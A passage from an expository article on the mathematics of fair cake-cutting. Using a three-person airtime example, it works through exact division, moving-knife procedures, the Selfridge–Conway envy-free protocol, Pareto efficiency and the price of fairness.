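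The empty piece gives the list (0, 0, 0) and the whole cake gives (18, 18, 18). The line between them passes through (6, 6, 6), so there must be a piece that Ann, Bob and Carol all value at 6. They all value the rest at 12. Applying the theorem to the rest splits it into two pieces that all three value at 6, however much they disagree about the value of any particular hour.

The same argument works for any number of pieces and any sizes. Choose weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that are not negative and add up to 1. Then the cake has a division into pieces $A_1, \dots, A_k$ with

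$$v_i(A_j) = w_j \, v_i(C) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every piece } j.$$

To derive it, we choose the first piece at the fraction $w_1$ along the line from the empty piece to the whole cake, so everyone values the rest at $1-w_1$ of the cake. We then take the fraction $w_2/(1-w_1)$ of that rest in the same way, and continue until only the last piece remains. This is called an exact division. The weights may be irrational, so the theorem also covers people with irrational entitlements, for whom the cloning trick fails.

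An exact division into $n$ pieces of equal weight is proportional, envy-free and equitable. Dubins and Spanier thus proved that envy-free divisions exist for any number of people, more than thirty years before Brams and Taylor published a finite protocol that finds one.

Gale (1993) cautions that arbitrary measurable pieces may be hard to obtain in practice. A 1987 result by Noga Alon, cited in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, removes much of this worry by showing that $n(k-1)$ cuts are enough to make $k$ pieces that each of the $n$ agents considers equal in value. For Ann, Bob and Carol this means six cuts. An easier solution for the airtime is to give each of them twenty minutes of every hour, which takes twelve cuts if they reverse their order every other hour.

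Complete agreement can be wasteful. Gale imagines two people sharing a loaf of bread that is symmetric about its middle. If they cut it there, both agree that each has exactly half. But if one loves crust and the other dislikes it, both do better when the first takes the two ends and the second takes the middle. In the airtime example, too, an exact division gives each agent 6, whereas the cuts at 2.25 and 3.75 give everyone more.

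### More than a fair share for everyone

Dubins and Spanier showed that everyone can get strictly more than $1/n$ of the cake if and only if at least two agents have different valuations. Steinhaus had already stated the "if" part in 1948, crediting Knaster.

One direction is immediate because if all agents share one valuation, the values of the $n$ shares add up to the value of the cake, so they cannot all exceed $1/n$ of it. To prove the other direction, one can start from an exact division and let two agents trade.

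Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each have twenty minutes of every hour, and everyone values each of these shares at 6. Bob gives Carol his part of the fourth hour, which he values at 1 and Carol values at 2. In return, Carol gives Bob her part of the third hour, which she values at 1⅓ and Bob values at 2. Bob now has 7 and Carol has 6⅔. Ann still has only 6, so Bob and Carol each give her six minutes of the last hour, and all three value each six-minute piece at 0.3. Ann ends up with 6.6, Bob with 6.7 and Carol with about 6.37.

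The general proof follows the same steps. Measure all values as fractions of the whole cake. If agents $i$ and $j$ have different valuations, there is a piece $P$ that $i$ values more highly than $j$ does. Since both value the whole cake at 1, $i$ values the rest, $R$, less highly than $j$ does. Divide $P$ and $R$ exactly among all the agents, so that everyone holds an $n$-th of each. Agent $i$ then gives $j$ a small fraction $y$ of $R$ and receives a small fraction $x$ of $P$. Both gain if

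$$\frac{v_i(R)}{v_i(P)} < \frac{x}{y} < \frac{v_j(R)}{v_j(P)},$$

where the right-hand side counts as infinite if $j$ sees no value in $P$. The left-hand ratio is smaller than the right-hand one, because $i$ values $P$ more and $R$ less, so a suitable rate of exchange exists. Lyapunov's theorem ensures that they can split off fractions on whose size everyone agrees. Finally, $i$ and $j$ each give the other agents a small part of what they hold, small enough to keep both of them above $1/n$.

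This proves that the division exists, but producing it is harder, because someone must first find a piece that two agents value differently and then make exact divisions. In 1986, Douglas Woodall published the first procedure for producing it, which starts with such a piece but does not need exact divisions.

Chèze extends the condition towards envy-freeness. The requirement is that in every group of $k$ agents, each member values her own share above the average of the group's shares. When $k=n$, everyone gets more than $1/n$, and when $k=2$, everyone strictly prefers her own share to every other. Chèze proves that such a division exists if and only if every group of $k$ agents contains two with different valuations. For example, suppose six people form three pairs, and valuations are identical only within each pair. They can meet the requirement for groups of three, since no three of them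 have the same valuation, but not for groups of two, since two people with the same valuation cannot each strictly prefer their own share.

### Exact halves with two knives

For two people, there is a procedure that finds an exact division. A. K. Austin published it in *The Mathematical Gazette* in 1982, and it uses two knives:

1. Ann holds one knife at the left end of the cake and the other at the point where she values the part between them at exactly half.
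2. She moves both knives to the right, always keeping half the cake between them by her own measure, until the right-hand knife reaches the end. The left-hand knife must then be where the right-hand one started.
3. Carol calls out when she too values the part between the knives at half, and they cut at both knives.
4. A coin toss decides who gets the middle part and who gets the two outer parts.

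There is always a moment when Carol can call. At the end of the sweep, the part between the knives is the part that lay outside them at the start. So if Carol values the part between the knives at $x$ at the start, she values the part between them at $18-x$ at the end. One of these values is at most 9 and the other is at least 9. The value changes continuously during the sweep, so it must equal 9 at some point.

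In the airtime example, Ann's knives are always three hours apart. Carol values the middle piece at 6 when it runs from 0 to 3, and at 12 when it runs from 3 to 6. While the left-hand knife crosses the first hour, the piece loses value to her at 1 per hour on the left and gains 6 per hour on the right, so it is worth $6+5t$ to her when that knife is at $t$. This equals 9 at $t=0.6$. The cuts therefore fall at 0.6 and 3.6, and both agents value both shares at 9.

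In cut-and-choose, the cutter got 9 and the chooser got 12 or 10.5, depending on who cut. Austin's procedure removes the chooser's advantage, but only by giving up the surplus. It also gives both agents a reason to be honest. If Carol called at $t=1$, she would value the middle at 11 and the outside at 7, and the coin toss might give her the outside. Gasarch explains in *Cut and Choose Misc* that this risk remains even if one agent knows the other's tastes.

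Applying the procedure again to each half gives four pieces that both agents value at one quarter each, with six cuts in all. Steven Brams, Alan Taylor and William Zwicker build on such pieces in *A moving-knife solution to the four-person envy-free cake-division problem*.

### Why no finite protocol can do the same

Gasarch also sketches a proof that no discrete protocol can guarantee exact halves, however many cuts it allows. In the proof, an opponent makes up Ann's and Carol's valuations as the protocol runs, so that no collection of the existing pieces is ever worth exactly half to both agents. This is true at the start, when the whole cake is the only piece.

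Suppose that after some cuts no collection of pieces is worth exactly half to both agents, and Ann now cuts one of the pieces in two. Her answer fixes her values for the two parts, but Carol's values only have to add up to what the piece was worth to her before. A collection that contains both parts or neither was already possible before the cut, so it is not worth half to both agents. Only finitely many collections contain just one of the parts, and each rules out at most one value for Carol's left-hand part. The opponent can choose from infinitely many values and so can avoid the forbidden ones. If Carol makes the cut, the roles are reversed. The protocol can therefore go on forever without producing two exact halves.

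Suitable cuts exist, but nobody has identified them. A referee can approximate them by repeated halving. On the airtime, he would try $t=1.5$, where Carol values the middle at 12, then 0.75 (where she values it at 9.75), 0.375 (7.875) and 0.5625 (8.8125). He would never reach the right answer, 0.6, because it is a fifth of the 3 hours that the left-hand knife travels, and repeated halving never lands exactly on a fifth.

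*The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting* shows that two agents can get within any error $\varepsilon$ of exact halves with on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, and that no method using two cuts can improve on that order. Making the error a thousand times smaller takes about ten more rounds of halving. The same order of queries is enough to approximate every moving-knife procedure known at the time, provided that the number of agents is fixed and that no agent's value per unit of length is arbitrarily large or small. *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* (2017) obtains a similar result for the amount of information the agents exchange. A knife's advantage over these queries is therefore that it is exact, though an error of a few seconds of airtime hardly matters in a practical division.

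Dubins and Spanier's own knife has no such advantage, because each agent's calling point depends only on her own valuation and the last cut, so a single query finds it. In Austin's procedure, the point where Carol calls also depends on how far apart Ann keeps the knives, and that distance can change at every moment. Proportionality also requires only that each share be worth at least a certain amount, which leaves room for disagreement, while exact halves require two equations to hold at once.

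Moving knives can also produce exact equitability. In a procedure from *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, the first agent slides a knife from the left. As it moves, the second agent keeps adjusting another knife so that the slice between the two is worth as much to him as the first slice is to the first agent. Each later agent does the same with the next slice. They stop when the last agent's knife reaches the right end. With Ann, Bob and Carol in that order, the cuts fall at about 2.29 and 3.86, and each agent values her or his own share at 48/7, or about 6.86. The procedure works for any number of agents if every part of the cake has some value to each of them.

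Exact division seems to be harder for three or more agents. Brânzei and Nisan conjectured in 2017 that even an approximate version for three agents, using the minimum number of cuts, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries. If they are right, no moving-knife procedure of the kind they define can produce exact thirds for three agents with that minimum number of cuts.

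## How does the Selfridge–Conway procedure remove envy among three people?

When the six hours of airtime were divided, last diminisher and the moving knife both left somebody who preferred another person's share. Brams and Taylor (1996), in *Envy-free procedures for n = 3 and n = 4*, say that all the proportional procedures for $n$ people that they had examined can leave such envy. They therefore set a higher standard, which requires that each participant have a strategy that guarantees her a share she considers at least tied for the best, whatever the others do.

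### A question from a puzzle book

According to Aziz, the physicist George Gamow and Marvin Stern asked in a 1958 book of mathematical puzzles whether a cake can always be divided without envy among any number of people. *Envy-free procedures for arbitrary n* (Brams and Taylor, 2011), a chapter first printed in 1996, describes the problem as finding a finite algorithm, which is harder than proving that an envy-free division exists. Dubins and Spanier's exact divisions are envy-free, so by 1961 it was clear that such a division always exists, and *Formulas for fairness* (Peterson, 1996) dates the first existence proofs to the 1940s. None of these proofs showed how to cut the cake.

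The American mathematician John Selfridge found a procedure for three people in about 1960. He did not publish it, but he told Richard Guy, who told many others. Some writers have added Guy's name to the procedure. The British mathematician John Conway discovered it independently and did not publish it either. Gale described it in his 1993 column and credited Selfridge alone.

Sources disagree on when Conway discovered the procedure. Scientific American's *The Mathematics of Cake Cutting* dates both his and Selfridge's discoveries to around 1960, whereas Freiberger's *Cut your cake and eat it (eventually)* places Selfridge's in the 1960s and Conway's later.

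### The two stages

Suppose Ann cuts, Bob trims and Carol chooses first. In the first stage they divide most of the cake:

1. Ann cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally.
2. If Bob values one piece above both of the others, he trims it until it is worth exactly as much to him as his second favourite, and puts the trimmings aside. If two pieces already tie for the top, he does nothing.
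3. Carol takes the piece she likes best.
4. Bob takes the better of the two pieces left. But if he trimmed a piece and Carol did not take it, he must take that one.
5. Ann takes the last piece.

If Bob trimmed nothing, the cake is now fully divided. Otherwise, either Bob or Carol holds the trimmed piece. Call that person the holder, and call the other one the divider. In the second stage they divide the trimmings:

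6. The divider cuts the trimmings into three parts of equal value to her or him.
7. The holder takes a part, then Ann takes one, and the divider keeps the last.

The obligation in step 4 does not hurt an honest Bob, because the trimmed piece is one of his two favourites. If Carol has already taken it, he takes the piece he trimmed it to match, as the teaching handout *Selfridge-Conway Procedure for Three Players* explains.

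*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* points out that the participants can run the procedure without a referee. According to Gale, they only have to be able to split a piece into equally good parts and trim one piece until it is as good as another. They don't need to assign numerical values to the pieces, as long as anyone who prefers $A$ to $X$ and $B$ to $Y$, where the pieces do not overlap, also prefers $A$ and $B$ together to $X$ and $Y$ together.

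Gale's version has a shortcut, which Freiberger and Scientific American also include. After Ann's cuts, Bob and Carol each point to their favourite piece. If they point to different pieces, each takes their own favourite, Ann takes the third piece, and nobody trims anything.

The shortcut saves three cuts but changes who gets what. Suppose Bob does the cutting and divides the six hours at 2.5 and 4. Ann prefers the left block and Carol the middle one, so with the shortcut they finish at once, with shares worth 7.5 to Ann, 6 to Bob and 8 to Carol. Without it, Ann, as trimmer, would cut half an hour off the left block, and after the second stage the shares would be worth 6.5 to Ann, 7 to Bob and about 8.67 to Carol. Both divisions are envy-free, but only Ann does better with the shortcut.

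### A run on the six hours

Ann first cuts the cake at 2 and 4, as in the lone-divider procedure. Bob values the three blocks at 3, 9 and 6, and Carol values them at 2, 10 and 6. Both want the middle block most, so the shortcut does not apply.

Bob values the right block at 6, so he trims the middle block until it is also worth 6 to him. The third hour alone is worth that much, so he cuts after it and sets the fourth hour aside. Carol now values the three pieces at 2, 4 and 6, so she takes the last two hours. Bob must take the trimmed piece because Carol left it, and Ann gets the first two hours.

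The fourth hour remains, the one Carol values most. Bob is the holder, so Carol divides it. Her value is spread evenly within the hour, so her three equal parts are twenty minutes each. Bob chooses a part, then Ann, and Carol keeps the last. The three value the final shares as follows:

| | Ann's share | Bob's share | Carol's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Bob | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Carol | 4 | 6 | 8 |

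Nobody values another share above their own. Ann and Bob each value Carol's share exactly as much as their own. Carol prefers her share to Bob's by 2, even though Bob got most of the middle block, which she wanted at the start.

### Why nobody envies anybody

Let $P$ be the piece that Bob trims, $P'$ what is left of it, and $T$ the trimmings. Call Ann's other two pieces $Q$ and $R$, where $Q$ is Bob's second favourite. After the first stage, nobody envies anybody:

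- Carol chose first, so she has the piece she likes best.
- Bob's trim made $v_B(P') = v_B(Q) \ge v_B(R)$. Carol can have taken only one of $P'$ and $Q$, so Bob has the other, and no piece is worth more to him.
- Either Carol or Bob has taken $P'$, so Ann has $Q$ or $R$. Each of these is worth a third of the cake to her, and $P'$ is worth no more than that.

Because values are additive, envy-free divisions of two separate parts of the cake combine into an envy-free division of both parts together. An envy-free division of $T$ would therefore complete the division of the whole cake, but finding one is the original problem on a smaller cake. Peterson describes an approximate solution in which the three people repeat the first stage on the trimmings, then on the trimmings of the trimmings, until what remains is too small for anyone to care about.

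Selfridge and Conway needed only one further stage because they did not try to divide $T$ without envy. In step 7, Ann may well prefer the holder's part of the trimmings to her own. Gasarch states in *Envy-Free Discrete Protocols* that the second stage gives an envy-free division of $T$, but his proof instead shows that nobody envies anybody's whole share, which is all that the procedure needs.

The holder, Ann and the divider receive the parts $T_h$, $T_A$ and $T_d$ of the trimmings $T$, respectively. The holder envied no one after the first stage and then took the part of $T$ they valued most, so they still envy no one. The divider also envied no one after the first stage and values all three parts equally, so they still envy no one either. It remains to show that Ann envies neither the holder nor the divider.

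She does not envy the divider, because each of them holds one of her original thirds and she chose her part of the trimmings first, so $v_A(T_A) \ge v_A(T_d)$. As for the holder, even the whole of $T$ would only restore the trimmed piece to its original size:

$$v_A(P') + v_A(T_h) \;\le\; v_A(P') + v_A(T) \;=\; v_A(P) \;=\; \frac{v_A(C)}{3}.$$

Ann has a whole third plus $T_A$, so she values her share at least as much as the holder's. This completes the proof that the division is envy-free. Since the three have divided the whole cake, it is also proportional.

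The proof does not assume that the other participants are honest. Ann's protection from envy depends only on her own equal cuts, her own choice of part, and the rules about who takes what. Bob is protected in the same way by his trim and Carol by her choice, and whichever of them divides the trimmings is protected by dividing them equally. An honest participant is therefore safe from envy even if the other two conspire, which meets Brams and Taylor's standard.

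### Domination

After the first stage, Ann would not envy the holder even if the holder received all of the trimmings. The older name for this relation is an irrevocable advantage, and Su identifies it as the reason the procedure ends. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (2015), by Aziz and Mackenzie, uses the word "dominates" instead. Nearly all later work on envy-free division builds on this relation.

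To define the relation in general, let $A_i$ be what agent $i$ holds so far, in a division that is envy-free up to this point, and let $U$ be the cake still undivided. Agent $i$ dominates agent $j$ if

$$v_i(A_i) - v_i(A_j) \ge v_i(U).$$

The left-hand side is $i$'s lead over $j$. The formula uses only $i$'s values, so domination depends on how $i$ sees the two shares, and $j$ may see them quite differently.

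Gasarch gives an example in which Alice values her own piece and Bob's at 2/5 of the cake each, Carol's at 1/10 and the undivided remainder at 1/10. Alice values her piece 3/10 more than Carol's, which is more than the remainder is worth to her, so she dominates Carol and would not envy her even if Carol got all of the remainder. She values Bob's piece the same as her own, so she would envy him if he got more of the remainder than she did.

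Aziz shows why domination lasts. If the agents give out more of $U$ without envy, agent $i$ values her new piece at least as highly as $j$'s, so her lead over $j$ cannot shrink. The undivided cake cannot gain value, so the inequality continues to hold. This protection is unnecessary in the second stage of Selfridge and Conway's procedure, because the three agents give out everything that is left in a single step.

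Ann's lead over the holder is $v_A(P) - v_A(P') = v_A(T)$. If Bob trims more, the remainder and Ann's lead grow by the same amount in her valuation. In the airtime example, she values her two hours at 6 and Bob's one hour at 3, so her lead is 3, which is also the fourth hour's value to her. In the loop described earlier, the number of rounds had no limit because Ann's lead could be tiny. Here her lead equals the remainder's value to her from the start, so she needs no rounds.

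Only this domination is certain. After the first stage on the airtime, Bob also happens to dominate Ann, because he values his hour at 6, Ann's share at 3 and the fourth hour at 3. Carol dominates nobody, because she values the fourth hour at 6 and leads Ann by only 4 and Bob by only 2.

### What the rules prevent

The order in the second stage follows from the only certain domination, which is Ann's over the holder. The person who cuts makes three parts she considers equal, so she is content with whichever one the other two leave. The first chooser is content as well. Only the second chooser is at risk, because the first may have taken the part she wanted. The second chooser is safe if she dominates the first, so the holder has to choose first and Ann second, and the remaining person has to cut.

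The example doesn't show this because everyone's value is spread evenly within each hour, so everyone finds the three twenty-minute parts equally good. Suppose instead that Carol's value is bunched within the fourth hour, so that the parts she considers equal last 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Ann and Bob value these parts at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In the correct order, Bob takes the 30-minute part, Ann the 20-minute part and Carol the 10-minute part. Ann's share is then worth 7 to her, and she values Bob's at 4.5 and Carol's at 6.5.

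Three changes to the order show what can go wrong:

- If Carol chose before Ann, she might take the 20 minutes, since all the parts are equal to her. Ann would then have 6.5 and value Carol's share at 7.
- If Ann chose before Bob, he would be safe in this run, but only because he happens to dominate her. Had Carol taken the first two hours in the first stage, Ann would hold the last two, which Bob values exactly as highly as his own hour. If she then took the 30 minutes, he would have 7 and value her share at 7.5.
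- If Bob cut the trimmings, Ann and Carol would have to choose one after the other. Whichever of them chose second might envy the other, because after the first stage Ann has no lead over Carol and Carol's lead over Ann need not be large enough.

Bob's obligation to take the trimmed piece matters when Carol takes neither of his two favourites. Suppose again that she takes the first two hours. Bob values the third hour and the last two hours at 6 each, so without the obligation he might take the last two hours and leave Ann with the third, which is worth only 3 to her. No division of the trimmings, the fourth hour, could then prevent envy. Ann would value each of the other shares at 6 or more, so she would need the whole fourth hour to stop envying them, but Bob would then envy her because she would hold the original middle block, which he values at 9.

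The obligation also discourages careless trimming, as a similar rule does in last diminisher. Suppose Bob cuts the middle block at 2.5 instead of 3, leaving a piece worth only 3 to him. Carol takes the last two hours, as before, and Bob must take the half-hour piece. He has first choice of the trimmings and takes a part worth about 3.33, which brings his total to about 6.33, but he values Carol's share at about 7.33. If he does not trim at all, Carol takes the middle block, which he values at 9, and he is left with 6. Ann also gets only 6, because there are no trimmings to share. In both cases Bob gets less than the 7 he would get under honest play, and he is the only one who envies anyone.

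### Five cuts and scattered shares

Ann makes two cuts, Bob makes at most one, and whoever divides the trimmings makes two, so the procedure takes at most five cuts. If Bob trims nothing, two are enough. Gasarch believed it was an open question whether a discrete procedure for three people could use only four cuts.

The number of questions is limited too. Someone who ran the procedure with Robertson–Webb queries, without the shortcut, would need at most 14:

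| | Queries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 cuts | divide the cake into thirds |
| Bob | 2 evaluations, 1 cut | compare the pieces and trim one |
| Carol | 3 evaluations | choose a piece |
| Divider | 2 cuts | divide the trimmings into thirds |
| Holder | 2 evaluations | choose a part of the trimmings |
| Ann | 2 evaluations | choose between the two parts left |

The other values that they need follow by subtraction. The procedure is therefore bounded.

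Five cuts leave six fragments, two for each person. Sometimes a person's two fragments are adjacent. In the airtime example, Bob can choose the first twenty minutes of the fourth hour, which directly follow his own hour. If Ann takes the middle twenty minutes, Carol gets the last twenty, which come just before her two hours. Bob then has an unbroken slot from 2 to 3⅓ and Carol has one from 3⅔ to 6, so two of the five cuts no longer separate one person's share from another's.

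Ann's share, however, is in two pieces, the first two hours and a twenty-minute piece that starts an hour and twenty minutes after the first ends. Someone always gets a disconnected share if Bob trims from one end of a piece and all three parts of the trimmings have some length. The other two people get the parts on either side of the middle part, so whoever takes the middle part cannot join it to the rest of their share. An envy-free division into three connected pieces always exists, but finding one requires different methods.

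### Why the same steps fail for four people

Suppose Dave joins the other three, and Ann cuts the cake into four pieces she values equally. Dave chooses first, then Carol, Bob and Ann. Two people choose before Bob, so he needs three pieces tied for best, and he may have to trim two to get them. Carol needs two pieces tied for best, so she may trim a third piece. That would leave only one piece whole. If Dave takes it, Ann is left with a trimmed piece and may envy him.

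An extra piece solves this part of the problem. If Ann cuts five equal pieces, at least two stay whole. Bob and Carol must each take a piece they trimmed if one is left. Gasarch shows that this always leaves a whole piece for Ann and that nobody envies anyone at this point. According to Peterson, five people need nine pieces at the start, six people need 17, and $n$ people need $2^{n-2}+1$. The formula gives three pieces for three people, so Selfridge and Conway needed no extra piece.

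But with a spare piece, Ann no longer dominates anyone. Her lead over someone with a trimmed piece is worth exactly what was cut off that piece. With three people, only the trimmings remained. Now the remainder also includes the piece nobody took, which, together with anything trimmed from it, is worth a fifth of the original cake to Ann. She therefore values the remainder at more than her lead over any of the others. Other people may also value the remainder very highly, and Gasarch notes that Bob could value it at nine tenths of the cake.

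Even if the spare piece did no harm, one domination would not be enough. Suppose one of the four cuts the remainder into equal parts and the other three choose in turn. The second chooser has to dominate the first, and the third has to dominate both of the people who chose before her. That makes three dominations, and for $n$ people the number is

$$0 + 1 + \dots + (n-2) = \frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2}.$$

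With three people, the procedure needs one domination, which the first stage automatically creates. With four, a procedure would have to create dominations deliberately, between people whose valuations cannot be known in advance.

When Gale wrote his column in 1993, nobody knew a four-person procedure as simple as Selfridge's. Brams and Taylor explain that repeated trimming works for any number of people if it can go on forever, and that they could make it finite only by complicating it considerably. Taylor told Peterson that the jump in difficulty from three people to four was far greater than any later jump, and that "there's something there that we don't fully understand". Aziz and Mackenzie found the first bounded discrete procedure for four people in 2015, which works by building up dominations.

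## How do the resulting divisions compare on the same cake?

The three classic procedures for more than two people have each divided the same six hours of airtime. In last diminisher, the order was Carol, Bob, Ann. In Dubins and Spanier's procedure, the knife moved from left to right, and in the Selfridge–Conway procedure, Ann cut and Bob trimmed.

| | Last diminisher | Dubins–Spanier | Selfridge–Conway |
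|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's share, to her | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Bob's share, to him | 7.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Carol's share, to her | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 22.5 | 24 | 22 |
| Who envies whom | Ann envies Carol | Ann and Bob envy Carol | nobody |
| Could someone gain at nobody's expense? | yes | no | yes |
| Cuts | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Connected pieces | all | all | all but Ann's |
| Agents served | any number | any number | three |

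All three divisions are proportional, but only the Selfridge–Conway division, which takes three more cuts, is free of envy.

Last diminisher and the moving knife gave different results only because Bob's target reset after Ann left under last diminisher but stayed fixed under the moving knife. Brams and colleagues show that if targets reset after each departure, there can be at most $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ cases of envy among $n$ people, or one among three. Their divide-and-conquer procedure has the same maximum but spreads the envy more evenly. With ten people, one person may envy up to eight others under the moving knife with resetting targets, but at most six under divide-and-conquer.

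The moving-knife procedure's high total is partly luck. If the knife had started from the right-hand end, all three agents would have called at 4, because each values the last two hours at 6. The total would then have been 21 if Ann or Bob had won the tie, and 19.5 if Carol had.

### Efficiency is a separate question

The highest possible total for a division of this cake is 24, which is reached when each hour goes to someone who values it most. The first two hours add 3 each if Ann gets them, the third adds 6 if Bob gets it, and the fourth adds 6 if Carol gets it. The last two add 3 each whoever gets them. The Dubins–Spanier division reaches this maximum, but two of the three people envy the third.

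A total adds Ann's points to Bob's, although the model provides no way to compare them. Economists often use a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency, which doesn't require adding points. A division is Pareto-efficient if no other division makes someone better off and no one worse off. A division with the largest possible total is always Pareto-efficient, because any division that made someone better off and no one worse off would have a larger total.

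The Selfridge–Conway division does not meet it. Ann and Bob each hold twenty minutes of the fourth hour, worth 1 to them and 2 to Carol. Suppose both give these minutes to Carol, and she gives each of them forty minutes of the last two hours, worth 2 to everyone. Carol's total stays the same, and Ann and Bob each gain 1. Ann now has the first two hours, Bob the third and Carol the fourth, and they share the last two equally. Everyone has 8 and values each of the other shares at 6 or less, so there is still no envy. The new division also needs one fewer cut.

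A trade can also improve the last-diminisher division. Bob holds the first half of the fourth hour, which is worth 1.5 to him and 3 to Carol. If Carol gives him 45 minutes of the last two hours for it, both gain 0.75. This trade requires separate slots, however. If each person must get a single block, no other division raises one of the values 6, 7.5 and 9 without lowering another.

*The efficiency of fair division* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues) suggests that most procedures miss efficient divisions because they use so little information about people's preferences. In the Selfridge–Conway procedure, for instance, Carol never reports how strongly she prefers the fourth hour to the fifth, so the procedure cannot find the trade.

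### Efficient and envy-free at once

Weller proved in 1985 that if shares may consist of separate parts, every cake has a division that is both Pareto-efficient and envy-free, whatever the agents' valuations. *Envy-Free Division of Land* (Segal-Halevi, Nitzan and colleagues, 2019) cautions that a share in such a division may consist of infinitely many disconnected pieces.

One way to derive the theorem uses the Nash solution, the division with the largest product of the agents' values. It is named after a bargaining rule that John Nash proposed in 1950. Operations researchers call the same rule "proportional fairness", which is a different requirement from proportionality in cake-cutting. On the airtime, the three procedures give products of 405, 432 and 392. The Nash solution gives each agent 8, for a product of 512. No division has a larger product, because three numbers with a total of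 at most 24 have the largest product when each is 8.

A strengthened form of Lyapunov's theorem ensures that some division attains the largest product. It is Pareto-efficient, since making someone better off at nobody's expense would raise the product. To see that it is also envy-free, let agent $i$ take a small fraction $t$ of agent $j$'s share, choosing a piece that both of them value at exactly that fraction. The product cannot rise, so

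$$\bigl(v_i(A_i) + t\,v_i(A_j)\bigr)\,(1-t)\,v_j(A_j) \;\le\; v_i(A_i)\,v_j(A_j).$$

Dividing by $v_j(A_j)$ and simplifying gives $(1-t)\,v_i(A_j) \le v_i(A_i)$. This holds for every $t$ between 0 and 1, so letting $t$ approach 0 gives $v_i(A_j) \le v_i(A_i)$, which means $i$ does not envy $j$.

The division that gives everyone 8 is also equitable, but this depends on the valuations in this example. Chèze cites a theorem that for some valuations no division is equitable, envy-free and Pareto-efficient at once, even if the pieces can be disconnected.

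### When everyone must get a single block

When each person receives a single connected block, a division can be called efficient if no other division into single blocks improves on it. David Gale argued that every envy-free division into single blocks is efficient. His proof compares an envy-free division with any other division into single blocks. If the blocks are the same and only the owners differ, nobody gains, because nobody preferred another block. Otherwise, some new block lies strictly inside an old one. Its new owner values it less than that old block, which she valued no more than her own old block, so she loses.

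The last step assumes that the part cut off the old block had some value to her. In *Cutting a Pie Is Not a Piece of Cake*, Barbanel, Brams and Stromquist (2009) point out that Gale's theorem needs an assumption he left implicit, that any stretch worthless to one agent is worthless to all. The theorem is false without it, and their counterexample fits the six hours exactly. Ann values the first hour at 6, the second at nothing and each later hour at 3. Bob and Carol value every hour at 3.

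In this example, the only envy-free divisions into single blocks give everyone two hours, worth 6 to each. However, the second hour is worth nothing to Ann. If she keeps only the first, and Bob and Carol divide the other five hours equally, Ann still has 6 and the others have 7.5 each. But she values the last block at 7.5, so she envies whoever has it. One more cut would remove this envy and leave everyone's value the same. Bob and Carol could each take half of the second hour and two of the later ones, and Ann would value all three shares at 6. One of the two would then have to accept a split slot.

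Chèze investigated how far one has to retreat from envy-freeness before the conflict disappears. He uses a slightly weaker form of the group condition that extended Dubins and Spanier's result. A division is $k$-proportional if nobody values her own share below the average of any group of $k$ agents to which she belongs:

$$v_i(A_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in J} v_i(A_j) \quad \text{for every group } J \text{ of } k \text{ agents and every } i \text{ in } J.$$

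The two ends of the scale are again proportionality, at $k=n$, and envy-freeness, at $k=2$. A division is $k$-proportional exactly when no agent values her share below the average of any $k-1 $ other shares. The average of any $k$ other shares is itself an average of the averages of $k-1$ of them, so every $k$-proportional division is also $(k+1)$-proportional, and the criterion gets stricter as $k$ falls.

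For three agents the scale consists only of its two ends. Four agents are enough for a step in between, and Chèze's four-agent example, mentioned at the start, is such a case. Each row of its matrix lists one agent's values for the four shares, as fractions of the cake:

| | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 | Share 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
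| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Agent 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Each agent receives the share with her own number. Agent 1 values any two of the other shares at most 2/3 in total, so their average is no more than the 1/3 at which she values her own. The same is true of agents 2 and 3, and agent 4 prefers her own share to all others. The division is therefore 3-proportional, but agents 1, 2 and 3 all envy agent 4.

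Chèze proves that the conflict with efficiency appears at the first step beyond proportionality when pieces must be connected. For some valuations, no division into single blocks is both $(n-1)$-proportional and Pareto-efficient. His proof enlarges the counterexample above. Suppose four people divide eight hours. Ann values the first hour at 2, the second at nothing and the others at 1 each, while everyone else values every hour at 1. The only 3-proportional divisions into single blocks give each person two hours. If Ann keeps only the first hour and the others split the remaining seven equally, she still has 2 and they have 2⅓ each. But two of their blocks lie entirely after the second hour, so Ann values each at 2⅓, and 3-proportionality fails.

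Proportionality itself never causes this conflict. Among the proportional divisions into single blocks, one has the largest total. Any improvement on it would also be proportional and have a larger total, so no improvement exists.

Chèze's examples require an hour that is worth nothing to one person. If Ann attached even a tiny value to the second hour, Gale's theorem would apply and the equal blocks would count as efficient, but only because Ann would lose that tiny value if the division were changed to benefit Bob and Carol. With the equal blocks, Bob and Carol would still miss out on almost all of their possible gain.

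### The price of fairness

The division with the largest total may be too unfair for people to accept. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis give the example of American air traffic. Researchers have proposed flight schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays, but most remain unused, apparently because some airlines would be worse off. The price of fairness measures how much of the total people must give up to satisfy a fairness criterion, by comparing the largest possible total with the largest total among fair divisions. The usual results are for the worst possible valuations, assuming everyone assigns the same value to the whole cake.

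On the airtime, fairness does not reduce the total value, because the division that gives everyone 8 is both proportional and envy-free and reaches the maximum of 24. With other valuations, fairness can lower the total. Suppose Bob values only the first three hours, at 6 each, Carol only the last three, also at 6 each, and Ann every hour at 3. The total is largest, at 36, when Bob takes the first three hours and Carol the last three. But a proportional division must give Ann at least 6, which means two hours, and each hour she takes lowers the total by 3. The best proportional total is therefore 30, a loss of one sixth. If Ann takes one hour from each of the others, nobody envies anybody, so in this example requiring envy-freeness does not lower the total any further.

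Caragiannis and colleagues use this construction for larger groups. Each of $m$ specialists wants a different part of the cake and nothing else, while the other $n-m$ people value the whole cake evenly. Giving the latter their due costs the fraction

$$1 - \left(\frac{m-1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

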